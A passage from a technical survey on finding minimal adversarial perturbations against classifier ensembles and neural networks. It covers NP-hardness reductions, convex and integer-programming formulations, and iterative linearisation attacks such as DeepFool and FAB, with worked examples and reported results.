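The conclusion is still correct, and another construction proves it for a plain majority vote at every p from 1 to ∞. It encodes 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem with n true-or-false variables and k clauses. Each clause lists three statements, such as "v_1 is true, or v_2 is true, or v_3 is false". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes at least one statement in every clause correct. The perturbation has a coordinate r_j for each variable and an extra coordinate r_0, and the members are as follows.

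- For each variable there are two members. One errs when r_j ≥ 1 and the other when −r_j ≥ 1, so no perturbation fools both.
- One member errs when r_0 ≥ 1.
- Each clause has a member. For the clause above, it errs when r_1 + r_2 − r_3 + 2r_0 ≥ 1.
- Another k members have gaps too large for any perturbation within the budget.

That makes 2n + 2k + 1 members, so a majority is n + k + 1. The attacker can reach a majority only by fooling one member of every pair, the r_0 member and all k clause members. With a budget of (n + 1)^(1/p), or 1 at p = ∞, this forces r_0 = 1 and every other r_j to be 1 or −1. A clause member then errs exactly when at least one of its three statements is correct. The attacker can therefore overturn the vote within this budget if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a polynomial-time method for finding the smallest perturbation would also solve 3-SAT in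 polynomial time.

For neural networks, the problem is hard even when the attacker must fool every member. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* that it is NP-hard to decide whether one bounded perturbation fools every network in an ensemble. For linear members, that question is a single convex problem.

### A convex loss in place of the search

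Perdomo and Singer also give a method that avoids going through the regions. In the notation of the joint problem, a two-class member's score for the correct label after the perturbation is b_i − a_i·r. Their reverse hinge loss is

max(b_i − a_i·r, 0),

which is zero exactly when member i is wrong or on its boundary. The attacker minimises the sum of these losses, weighted by π_i, over all r with ‖r‖2 ≤ ε. The sum is convex, so projected gradient descent works. Each step moves r against the gradient and, if r has left the ball of radius ε, scales it back to the surface. When the normals have length 1, about ε²/δ² steps bring the weighted loss to within δ of its minimum.

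If some perturbation within the budget fools every member, the minimum loss is zero, and gradient descent approaches it without searching over groups. A small remaining loss δ can still leave member i short of its boundary by as much as δ/π_i. Requiring gaps slightly larger than b_i avoids this.

When no single perturbation fools every member, minimising the weighted loss may give a perturbation that fools none of them. Suppose two members depend on the same single feature, which the attacker changes by r. One errs when r ≥ 1, the other when r ≤ −1, and the system draws each with probability 1/2. The weighted loss is then ½(1 − r) + ½(1 + r) = 1 for every r between −1 and 1. With a budget of 1, the method may return r = 0, which fools neither member, although r = 1 fools one.

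### Why the attacker randomises

Gross and colleagues use almost the same example to show why a fixed perturbation isn't enough. If the defender can choose the member after learning how the attacker behaves, a fixed perturbation to the right always fails, because the defender picks the member that errs only on the left. An attacker who moves left or right with equal probability makes each member err half the time. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would let the defender pick the member that errs only 20% of the time.

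Perdomo and Singer treat this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations within the budget, to maximise the smallest error probability among the members. They solve it with multiplicative weights, starting with equal π_i. In each round, the algorithm computes the best response to the current π_i, multiplies π_i by 1 − β for every member that this perturbation fooled, where β is a small constant, and rescales the π_i to sum to 1. Members that were not fooled gain weight, so later perturbations concentrate on them. The final attack uses the perturbation from a randomly chosen round.

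Their analysis guarantees a result within δ of the optimum after 4 ln(m)/δ² rounds, which is 644 for five members and δ = 0.1, but they ran 30. The attacker doesn't need many different perturbations either. For a single input, Gross and colleagues bound the number at 2^m, and the standard theory of matrix games lowers this bound to m for an optimal attack.

Their digit experiment used five support vector machines for the digits 0 and 1 and another five for the digits 0 to 2, with 100 test images for each task. The ℓ2 budgets were 2.3 and 1.3. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

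| Attack | Two digits: mean | Two digits: highest | Three digits: mean | Three digits: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack made for one member | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 33.8% | 65% | 31.4% | 55% |
| Best single perturbation, exact | 12.8% | 34% | 12% | 30% |
| Randomised, reverse hinge loss | 29.7% | 42% | 34.6% | 52% |
| Randomised, exact | 13.6% | 15% | 13.4% | 16.8% |

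Randomising lowered the highest accuracy by 19 and 13 percentage points and raised the mean by at most 1.4. An attack made for one member didn't affect the other four, because the members relied on largely different features. Even with a budget of 40, this attack left the highest accuracy at or above 99% on three digits.

The reverse hinge loss did worse than the best single perturbation on both tasks. With three digits, Perdomo and Singer used a nonconvex multiclass variant of it. They chose budgets between the smallest and the largest distance from an image to a member's boundary. A budget above the largest distance doesn't guarantee that one perturbation can fool all the members, although they claim it does. For example, two members with perpendicular normals and distances of 1 need a common perturbation of size √2, and members that rely on different features are close to this case.

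### Why an attack on the average can miss

Attacking the averaged classifier involves only one constraint, but it may fool only one member. Suppose three members have normals (4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with a gap of 1. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings the average to its boundary is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). It moves the first member's score by 2.67, more than the 1 needed to reach its boundary, and the other two by only 0.17 each. A member drawn uniformly at random is therefore still right two times in three, and a majority vote is still right. Multiplying a member's scores by 4 doesn't change its answers, but it directs most of the attack on the average at that member.

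Perdomo and Singer point out that gradient attacks on the average have a related weakness. A member that already answers wrongly still pulls the gradient towards its own normal. With the reverse hinge loss, such a member contributes nothing to the gradient.

This weakness matters for claims that randomised ensembles are robust. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that the usual gradient attack on the expected loss can miss successful perturbations even when the members are linear. The paper's attack goes through the members one at a time and keeps a step only if the expected error rises. Under that attack, randomised ensembles of networks were less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

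Randomising can still help a defender, under a condition that is easy to derive for two members. For a given budget, let P_1 be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool only member 1, and P_2 the share on which only member 2 is vulnerable. Let P_either be the share on which a perturbation can fool either member but never both, and P_both the share on which one perturbation fools both. If the system draws member 1 with probability π, the attacker can achieve an expected error of

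πP_1 + (1 − π)P_2 + max(π, 1 − π)P_either + P_both.

As a function of π, the error consists of two straight pieces that meet at π = 1/2, so at least one of the values 0, 1/2 and 1 minimizes it. Drawing the members with equal probability gives a lower error than either member alone exactly when P_either is greater than |P_1 − P_2|. For example, if P_1 = 0.1, P_2 = 0.2, P_either = 0.3 and P_both = 0.1, the error is 0.5 for member 1 alone, 0.6 for member 2 alone and 0.4 for the equal-probability draw. No choice of π reduces the error below P_both.

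### A binary variable for each vote

For voting support vector machines, *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* leaves the choice of members to an integer programming solver. Each member gets a variable z_i that must be 0 or 1:

minimise z_1 + … + z_m subject to b_i − a_i·r ≤ M_i z_i for every i and ‖r‖p ≤ ε.

If z_i = 0, the constraint requires member i to err. If z_i = 1 and M_i is large enough, every r within the budget satisfies the constraint. The minimum is therefore the smallest number of members the attacker must leave unfooled, and with fifteen members the vote changes if that number is seven or less. For p = 1 and p = ∞ the programme is linear apart from the binary variables, and for p = 2 it has a quadratic constraint.

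The min-radius form minimises ‖r‖p under the same constraints on the members, together with z_1 + … + z_m ≤ 7. The norm of any known perturbation that changes the vote can serve as a provisional budget for setting the M_i.

The solver first lets each z_i take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a convex problem and a lower bound. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1 in turn, computes a bound for each case, and drops the cases that can't improve on the best perturbation found so far. Large values of M_i make the bounds weak because, at r = 0, z_i = b_i/M_i is enough to satisfy member i's constraint in the relaxed problem, and this is close to zero when M_i is large. The paper sets M_i to ‖w_i‖2(‖x‖2 + R) + |c_i|, where R is the largest Euclidean length within the budget. Hölder's inequality allows the smaller value b_i + ε‖a_i‖q. For a weight vector of length 1, an image of length 9.3,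 no constant term, a gap of 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, this reduces M_i from 10.3 to 1.5 and raises the fractional z_i at r = 0 from 0.05 to 0.33.

The paper also removes every member whose single-constraint distance exceeds the budget before calling the solver. Its main experiments used fifteen members and between 5 and 64 features, with a limit of two hours per programme. The exact method took longer to train as the budget grew. The experiments that varied the number of members, up to 75, left out the 64-feature digit images because of the computation time. For larger problems, the paper proposes a heuristic that uses the whole budget along a weighted average of the members' normals, with more weight on members whose boundaries are farther away. This takes almost no computation but gives no guarantee.

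### Decision stumps and a shared budget

A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. An ensemble adds the outputs of many stumps, and the sign of the total determines the class. Grouping the stumps by feature turns the total into a sum of step functions, one for each feature. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to decide whether a perturbation of size at most ε can change the class.

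At p = ∞, each feature can move by up to ε independently of the others. The attacker can therefore find the most damaging reachable value of each step function and add these values up in polynomial time. At p = 0, which isn't a norm, the limit is on the number of features that may change. The attacker computes the largest drop each feature can cause, sorts the features by that drop, and changes as many of the top ones as the limit allows.

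For any finite p, the features share a budget, because |r_1|^p + … + |r_d|^p can't exceed ε^p. Suppose the budget ε is 5, and three features must move by 2, 3 and 4 to cross their thresholds, which lowers the total score by 3, 4 and 5 respectively. At p = ∞ all three can cross, and the score falls by 12. At p = 2 the squares may add up to 25, so the second and third can cross, and the score falls by 9. At p = 1 the best choice is the first and second, which lowers the score by 7.

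This is the knapsack problem, which asks whether some items of total weight at most W have a total value of at least V. Wang and colleagues use it to prove that the attacker's decision problem is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞. They give each item a feature. An item of weight w becomes a threshold at distance w^(1/p), its value becomes the drop in score, and the budget is W^(1/p). The proof is imprecise about scores of exactly zero, but with whole-number values, a starting score of V − ½ avoids the problem.

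At p = ∞, each feature can change by the full budget regardless of the others, so the smallest perturbation is easy to compute for stumps, but it remains hard to compute for a majority vote of linear members. In the 3-SAT construction, fooling different members can require opposite changes to the same feature, and r_j ≥ 1 and −r_j ≥ 1 can't both hold, however much that feature is allowed to change.

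Wang and colleagues adapt a well-known approximate solution to the knapsack problem. They divide the budget into small steps and, adding one feature at a time, compute the lowest score that the first j features can reach for each amount of budget used. Rounding always favours the attacker, so if the final score keeps its sign, the input is provably safe. They tested this on five datasets with ensembles of 20 stumps and ℓ1 perturbations. The share of test inputs that the method couldn't certify as correct was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than an exact integer programme.

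With deeper trees, members can conflict again. Each leaf of a single tree corresponds to a box in the input space. Clipping the input's coordinates to the box gives the nearest point for every p, so checking every leaf solves the problem exactly. In an ensemble, the attacker has to choose one leaf from each tree so that all the boxes share a point. Twenty trees with eight leaves each allow about 10^18 combinations, and the problem is NP-complete for every p, including ∞.

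### Nearest neighbours, one polyhedron at a time

A search over many convex problems can be manageable when their number grows slowly and good bounds eliminate most of them. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute the exact smallest adversarial perturbation for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example.

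Pick a training example x_j from a wrong class. The perturbed input x + r must be at least as close to x_j as to every example x_i of the correct class. With Euclidean distance, the term ‖x + r‖² appears on both sides of the squared comparison and cancels, which leaves

(x_j − x_i)·r ≥ (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²)/2.

Each constraint is one row of a joint problem. For each wrong-class example x_j, the points that satisfy all the rows form a polyhedron around x_j, and the minimal perturbation leads to the nearest of these polyhedra. There is one problem per wrong-class example, so the number of problems grows linearly with the training set rather than exponentially.

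For an MNIST image and the ℓ2 norm, there are still about 54,000 quadratic programmes, each with thousands of rows. Wang and colleagues sort the wrong-class examples by distance from x and solve the programme for the nearest one first, which gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. For each later example, they compute single-constraint distances for a few rows, which are dual bounds with one non-zero multiplier, and skip the programme if any of these exceeds the upper bound. They solved an average of 2.53 programmes per image, compared with 25.5 without the sorting. About 50 constraints were active at the solutions they examined, so they solve each dual by repeatedly adjusting the most promising multiplier and leave most others at zero.

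The exact ℓ2 minimum averaged 1.491 over 100 MNIST images. The single-constraint bounds averaged 1.370, and solving only the first programme gave 1.530. Moving in a straight line towards a wrong-class example gave 1.755, taking the best of ten tries. Such a line can reach the polyhedron at a point many times farther away than the nearest one.

The search grows quickly when K neighbours vote. With K = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs two wrong-class examples among the three nearest and can ignore one example of the correct class. With 6,000 examples in each class, there are about 10^11 programmes to solve. Wang and colleagues use bounds instead. For the digits 0 and 8, the average lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 at K = 1, but 2.18 and 3.79 at K = 9.

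The linear constraints depend on Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, analysed classifiers that compare an input with a smaller set of learned examples, called prototypes. They varied both the distance used to find the nearest prototype and the norm used to measure the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Distance to prototypes | ℓ1 perturbation | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ∞ perturbation |
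|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the first row, as for stumps, the result depends on whether the budget's norm couples the features. If the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, moving a coordinate towards its value in the wrong-class prototype never makes any comparison worse for the attacker. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can therefore move every coordinate as far towards that prototype as the budget allows, and bisection finds the smallest budget that works. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, moving one coordinate further leaves less for the others, so the attacker again has to choose which coordinates to move.

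## How are these solutions used on neural networks by repeated linearisation?

A neural network's score isn't linear in its input, so no fixed matrix A describes when the network's output is wrong. Repeated linearisation uses the scores and gradients at the current input to set up a linear joint problem, and solves it to find the next step. It then moves the input by that step, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until every member produces the output the attacker wants.

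Let r be the perturbation so far, and let g_i(r) be the lead of the class that the attacker wants from member i over its strongest rival. The attack needs g_i(r) ≥ 0 for every member. For a further step s, the linearised condition is

∇g_i(r)·s ≥ −g_i(r),

which is a row with normal a_i = ∇g_i(r) and gap b_i = −g_i(r).

An algorithm can minimise either the step, ‖s‖p, or the whole perturbation, ‖r + s‖p. In both problems, all the constraints must hold at once. For the second, substituting r′ = r + s turns each constraint a_i·s ≥ b_i into a_i·r′ ≥ b_i + a_i·r. Only the gaps change, so the solvers for linear classifiers still apply.

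Where the algorithm stops depends on whether it minimises each step or the whole perturbation r. If it minimises the step, it stops wherever it first reaches the boundary, because the smallest remaining step is zero. If it minimises the whole perturbation, it stops only when r solves the problem linearised at r. The multipliers of that problem then also satisfy the optimality conditions of the nonlinear problem, so r is a candidate for a local minimum.

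### One network: DeepFool and FAB

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) minimises the step for a single network. In each round, it linearises the lead of every wrong class, computes the single-constraint distance to each linearised boundary, and uses the formula for one constraint to move to the nearest. It stops when the label changes. The loop often converges to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

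On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 1.1 seconds each to compute. Those from an older penalty method averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds each, while those from the fast gradient sign method averaged 12%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

For example, suppose a network with two input features misclassifies its input when the perturbation r satisfies r_1(1 + r_2) ≥ 3. At r = 0 the normal is (1, 0) and the gap is 3, so DeepFool moves to (3, 0), which is on the boundary, and stops. This perturbation has ℓ2 size 3, while the smallest is about (1.465, 1.048), with size 1.80.

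The perturbation (3, 0) is not an ℓ2 minimum, because the gradient there is (1, 3) and at a minimum the two are parallel. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) notes that DeepFool's convergence result guarantees that the final point is on the boundary, but not that the perturbation is parallel to the gradient. The paper adds a step that projects the perturbation onto the gradient direction, which gives (0.3, 0.9) here. At a boundary point, this is the same as minimising the whole perturbation under the linearised constraint. If every round minimises the whole perturbation, r_1 takes the values 3, 0.3, 1.68, 0.99 and 1.57, and eventually converges to 1.465.

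FAB combines the two objectives. At each round, Croce and Hein project both the current point and the original input onto the same linearised boundary, within the pixel bounds, and take a weighted average:

next point = (1 − α) · (projected current point) + α · (projected original input).

The weight α is the current point's distance to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of both distances, capped at 0.1 in most of their experiments. Each projection also overshoots slightly, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to help cross the true boundary.

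Near the boundary, α and the pull towards the original input would almost vanish. So whenever FAB finds an adversarial point, it records the point and moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input. If the boundary is flat, the next α is then about 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. After the last round, FAB searches the line between the best point and the original input, with three more network evaluations. It can also restart from random points whose distance from the original input is half the size of the best perturbation so far.

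Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five ℓ2 thresholds. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts, so FAB found many small perturbations that DeepFool missed.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because the gap and the gradient scale by the same factor. It can change the results of attacks that follow the gradient of the training loss. Projected gradient descent left one defended CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% accuracy, but after Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, it left 12.9%. FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

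### Several networks with prescribed labels

*Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* (Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2020) extends DeepFool to a set of m networks under the ℓ2 norm. The attacker supplies one or more target patterns, each of which prescribes a wrong class for each network. The attack succeeds when the networks' predictions match any of these patterns.

For each pattern, the algorithm compares a network's target class only with the highest-scoring other class. Six networks with 1,000 classes therefore give six rows instead of the 5,994 needed to compare the target with every other class. If another class overtakes the target during the step, the next round compares the target with that class.

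Dividing each row by ‖a_i‖2 gives a unit normal n_i and the single-constraint distance δ_i = b_i/‖a_i‖2. The algorithm then repeats the following steps.

1. For each pattern, leave out the networks that already predict their target and compute an approximately smallest step for the others.
2. Choose the pattern with the shortest step.
3. If that step is longer than a fixed limit η, shorten it to length η.
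4. Apply it and recompute the predictions and gradients.

Each round takes 2m passes through the networks per pattern, one forward and one backward for each network.

Megyeri and colleagues tried three substitutes for the quadratic programme in step 1. MAX corrects only the network j with the largest distance:

s = δ_j n_j.

AVG moves in an average direction, weighted by the distances, and uses the largest distance as its length:

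s = δ_j v/‖v‖2, where v = Σ_i δ_i n_i.

PINV requires every network to land exactly on its linearised boundary. With the n_i as the rows of W and the δ_i in a vector δ, the smallest such step is

s = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ.

These formulas differ from those printed in the paper, where the vectors w_i point away from the target class and the inequality w_i·r ≤ f′_i has a negative right-hand side. The step f′_i w_i satisfies this inequality, but the paper prints −f′_i w_i, which moves away from the target. The printed pseudo-inverse, (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, doesn't exist when there are fewer networks than pixel values. Megyeri and colleagues had the signs right in their preliminary paper.

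They avoided an exact solver because it would have to run many times, and because the linearised constraints may have no solution even when the nonlinear ones do. Neither reason is strong for a small set of networks. The dual of the quadratic programme has only m unknowns, so for six networks solving it takes far less computation than computing the gradients. Their formulation has no pixel bounds, so the linearised constraints always have a solution if their normals are linearly independent. Six gradients in 150,528 dimensions would normally be independent, although they can still be nearly opposed.

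### What the substitutes give up

Two linear members with normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are enough for the three methods to give different results. The table gives the final ℓ2 size of the perturbation with no step limit.

| Gaps | Exact minimum | MAX | AVG | PINV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.118 | 1.281 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.070 | 3.162 |

With equal gaps, MAX fools the first member at (1, 0) and then moves along the second normal to (1.24, 0.32), which takes it further past the first boundary than necessary. AVG moves in the right direction from the start but takes several rounds to approach the solution. With gaps of 3 and 1, the perturbation (3, 0) already fools both members. PINV still enforces equality, so it goes to (3, −1), which brings the second member back to its boundary. AVG moves partly along the second normal, which is unnecessary.

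For linear members, AVG's first step is never longer than the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints at once, because its length is the largest of the distances to the individual constraints. Later steps can still make the total perturbation larger than that minimum, as in the second row.

MAX can be slow when the normals point in nearly opposite directions, because correcting one member undoes part of the other's correction. For the earlier example with normals (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) and gaps of 1, MAX needs 27 steps to get within 0.01 of the solution (1, 3), while PINV reaches it in one step.

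### The ImageNet experiments

Megyeri and colleagues attacked three sets of publicly available networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One set had three small networks with different architectures, another had three DenseNets of different sizes, and the third combined all six. From 100 random training images, they kept those that every network in a set classified correctly, which left between 52 and 74 images per set.

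They used four kinds of pattern. The "random" pattern gave each network a randomly drawn wrong label. The "reverse" pattern gave all the networks the label they jointly ranked lowest for the image. The "diverse" pattern took labels from the bottom ten and chose the combination whose attack directions were least alike. The "consistent" pattern allowed any of ten high-ranking wrong labels, as long as all the networks predicted the same one.

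Every attack succeeded, and even with all six networks, the average change was less than 1% of the pixel value range. The consistent attack needed the smallest perturbations, and the harder patterns took far more rounds. The three architecturally different networks needed larger perturbations than the DenseNets. Megyeri and colleagues had expected the reverse, because similar networks should rarely assign unrelated labels to the same input.

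PINV gave the largest perturbations, but by a surprisingly small margin. The table shows the mean number of rounds for the consistent attack with η = 10, where pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| Networks | MAX | AVG | PINV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small networks | 25.9 | 16.9 | 14.9 |
| Three DenseNets | 25.9 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| All six | 57.9 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

Attacking a single network took 6.5 to 9.2 rounds. Megyeri and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the number of networks. This fits the results for MAX, which corrects one network at a time, but doubling the number of networks increased the rounds for AVG and PINV by only 60–70%.

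In the experiments, small perturbations can produce even contradictory labels. We can't tell from these results how far from optimal the substitutes are on real networks, because the paper doesn't compare them with an exact quadratic programme in each round or give lower bounds.

The preliminary paper also covered attacks that fool one network while the others stay correct. In each round, the algorithm computes one step to fool the target network and another to correct any other network whose prediction has changed, then takes the longer step. It succeeded on every image for three of the four sets of eight networks. For the fourth set, which had the smallest networks, it failed on 0.2–3.5% of images, depending on which network was the target.

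Other researchers have found similar freedom to choose the labels. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) attacked each of the 15 non-empty subsets of four classifiers. Its attack gave each classifier in the subset a random target label and left the other classifiers' outputs unchanged. *Multi-attacks* (2023) used many images instead of many networks, and looked for one perturbation that sends the images to separately chosen labels.

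*QuadAttack* (2023) also returns to the exact quadratic programme, but for a different attack on a single network, one that prescribes the order of the network's top K classes. If the top three of five classes must be 2, 3 and 1, in that order, then class 2 must score higher than class 3, class 3 higher than class 1, and class 1 higher than classes 4 and 5. These conditions are nonlinear in the pixels but exactly linear in the features that enter the network's last layer. The attack solves a quadratic programme for the nearest feature vector that satisfies them, then uses a gradient step to move the image's features towards it. The nearest point in feature space need not correspond to the smallest change in the image, so the attack has to balance success against perturbation size separately.

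### What changes for other norms

For general p, the problem in each round is the p-norm programme from the linear case. With only a few networks, the gradients will usually still take most of the computation.

MAX extends directly to a general ℓp norm. It computes the distances as b_i/‖a_i‖q and takes the single-constraint step for the constraint with the largest distance. AVG is harder to extend, because for p ≠ 2 the smallest step for a combined constraint doesn't point in the same direction as the average of the separate steps. One consistent version adds the normals, each divided by its ℓq norm and weighted by its distance, and applies the single-constraint formula to the sum. The limit η should also apply to the ℓp norm of the step.

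PINV no longer gives the smallest step that puts every member on its boundary, because the pseudo-inverse minimises the ℓ2 norm. In the earlier three-feature example, PINV gives the same step, (0.333, 1.333, 1.667), for every p.

| Norm | Size of the pseudo-inverse solution | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3.33 | 3 |
| ℓ6 | 1.733 | 1.684 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The right replacement minimises ‖s‖p subject to the same equations, which requires an iterative solver for most p.

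Small values of p also make the linearisation less reliable. At p = 1, the whole step for one constraint alters a single pixel, and even a change within the pixel bounds may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

### When the linearisation misleads

A small gradient can cause a large overshoot. Suppose a network has one input feature and its score for the correct class is 4 − (r + 0.1)². The nearest boundary point is r = 1.9. At r = 0 the score is 3.99 and falls at a rate of only 0.2, so DeepFool takes a step of 19.95. This step changes the label, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation more than ten times as large as needed. If each step is capped at η = 1, the attack takes two steps and ends at 2. With η = 0.5 it takes four and ends at 1.95.

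Megyeri and colleagues saw the same trade-off on ImageNet, where a smaller η gave smaller perturbations but took more rounds. The improvement over DeepFool was marked for one network, NASNetMobile.

The linearised constraints can also contradict each other when the true ones don't. With one feature, suppose the first member errs when r ≥ 1 and the second when (r − 0.5)² ≥ 4. The perturbation r = 2.5 makes both err. But for a step s from r = 0, the second member's linearised condition is −s ≥ 3.75, while the first member's is s ≥ 1. With many features, exact contradictions are less likely, but pixel bounds can leave no solution, and nearly opposite gradients can make the smallest solution very large.

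One way to continue is to look for the step that comes closest to meeting all the constraints:

minimise t subject to a_i·s ≥ b_i − t for every i, ‖s‖p ≤ η and t ≥ 0.

This problem is convex and always has a solution. The step limit also keeps nearly opposite gradients from producing a huge step.

**Cycling.** Minimising the whole perturbation can fail even when the nonlinear problem is convex. Suppose a network errs when r_2 ≥ 1 + r_1², so that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (0, 1). Linearising at a point with r_1 = c gives the constraint r_2 − 2c r_1 ≥ 1 − c². For |c| < 1, its smallest solution is

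(−2c, 1) · (1 − c²)/(1 + 4c²).

When c is small, the first coordinate changes from c to about −2c. Starting from r_1 = 0.1, it becomes −0.19, then 0.32, then −0.41, and the method eventually alternates between (0.408, 0.5) and (−0.408, 0.5), neither of which changes the label.

Near a minimum where the boundary bends away from the input, each round multiplies a small sideways error by about −D/R, where D is the distance to the boundary and R is the boundary's radius of curvature. The method therefore converges when R is greater than D and oscillates when R is smaller. In this example D = 1 and R = 1/2, so D/R is 2, compared with about 0.68 in the DeepFool example.

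Moving only part of the way to each new solution removes the oscillation. In this example, moving a third of the way almost eliminates a small error. FAB's weighted average has a similar effect: with α = 0.1, each step reduces the sideways error to about 0.7 times its previous size instead of doubling it. A fixed step limit is less effective because it leaves a cycle about η wide.

A trust-region method adjusts the step limit η between iterations. It solves the linearised problem within a ball of radius η, where the approximation is assumed to be accurate, and compares the predicted improvement with the actual one. If the actual improvement is much smaller, it rejects the step and reduces η. If the two agree well, it accepts the step and may increase η. Megyeri and colleagues relate their fixed limit to these methods and suggest that a changing η could work better. Because a step may reduce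 the perturbation's size while increasing a gap, the comparison needs one measure that combines both, such as a penalty function.

### Exact solutions inside a linear region

Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are linear within regions of the input space. As long as every unit's input stays on the same side of zero, the gradient doesn't change and the linearisation has no error. One linear inequality per unit enforces this, and max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values, add similar inequalities.

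*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* combines these inequalities with the constraint for a wrong class and the pixel bounds. The solution to this joint problem is the exact minimum within that region. Solving it for every region and every wrong class would give the global minimum, but there are far too many regions.

The attack therefore searches at random. It starts from an adversarial point on the line between the input and a training image of another class, then samples points near the best solution so far. With probability 0.8 it samples on the side facing the original input. It solves the problem in each new region and keeps any improvement, usually checking 400 or 500 regions per starting point.

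With 2.8 million units and 3,072 pixel values, the constraint matrix A would have 8.6 billion entries. The solver never builds A and only computes products with it. Computing Az takes a forward pass through the network, and computing Aᵀμ takes a forward and a backward pass. The solver works on the dual problem, so it can abandon a region as soon as the dual bound exceeds the size of the best perturbation found.

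The solver runs at most 500 iterations and returns an approximate solution. If that point isn't adversarial, the attack tries a point slightly further along the same line. The region search still did much better than DeepFool in some cases. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 was 93.2% under DeepFool, 74.8% under projected gradient descent with 10,000 restarts, and 25.8% under the region search.

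The construction also extends to ensembles of ReLU networks. All members are linear on each intersection of their individual linear regions, and the constraints for fooling them add rows to the joint problem. The attacker can solve this problem within each intersection for any p.

### Linearising once: hierarchical classifiers

Some classifiers group their classes into broader ones, such as "shoes" for sandals, sneakers and boots. Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael (2022), in *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks*, studied attacks that must change the broad class. Such an attack succeeds when some label outside the true group scores higher than every label inside it. For clothing images with ten labels, four of them tops, an attack on a shirt has six possible outside labels, and each gives a joint problem with four rows, one for each top.

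The method solves the problem for each label outside the image's broad class and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the broad class. A faster version tries only the outside label with the highest score on the original image. That label gave the smallest perturbation for 788 of 1,000 images.

Unlike DeepFool, their attack linearises the scores only at the original input. To allow for the linearisation error, they require the outside label to win by a margin, which they set to 10 for the network's scores before the final normalisation.

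Their solver uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It introduces a vector z ≥ 0 for the amounts by which the constraints exceed their gaps, so that Ar − z = b. A vector v accumulates the remaining errors in this equation. For the squared ℓ2 norm and a positive constant ρ, each iteration computes

r ← ρ(2I + ρAᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(b + z − v),

z ← max(0, Ar − b + v),

v ← v + Ar − b − z.

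The update for r balances the size of the perturbation against the error in the equation, and the update for z restores the inequality constraints. The printed update for z has a sign error, which this version corrects.

Alkhouri and colleagues invert a d × d matrix before the first iteration, which takes work that grows as d³. This isn't necessary when the number of constraints, m, is small, because (2I + ρAᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ equals Aᵀ(2I + ρAAᵀ)⁻¹, which needs only an m × m inverse. Pixel bounds add a multiple of the identity to AᵀA, so an m × m inverse is still enough.

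ADMM's speed advantage depended on the problem. With 1,000 signals and a detector that identifies a transmitted sequence, ADMM took 48 seconds and CVX took 2,900. With 1,000 clothing images and a neural network, ADMM took 427 seconds and CVXPY, a comparable Python tool, took 257.

On the clothing images, both solvers changed the broad class in 96–97% of cases. The average relative ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 16.1% with ADMM and 18.4% with CVXPY. CVXPY solves the linearised problem exactly, so its solution can't be larger than another that meets the same constraints. ADMM therefore probably stopped, after ten iterations, before its perturbations met the full margin. They still changed the class because the margin was larger than most images needed. Recomputing the gradients after each step would reduce the need for such a margin, but would take more passes through the network.

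## How do penalties and multipliers replace hard constraints?

Repeated linearisation solves a constrained problem in every round. Penalty methods instead move the constraints into the objective, so that an ordinary gradient method can handle the whole problem. Let h_i(r) be member i's shortfall, which is how far its scores at x + r still are from the answer the attacker needs. For a linear member it is b_i − a_i·r, and for a network that may give any wrong answer it is the correct class's lead over the best other class. The attack succeeds when h_i(r) ≤ 0 for every member. A quadratic penalty method minimises

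‖r‖p^p/p + (ρ/2) Σ_i max(0, h_i(r))²

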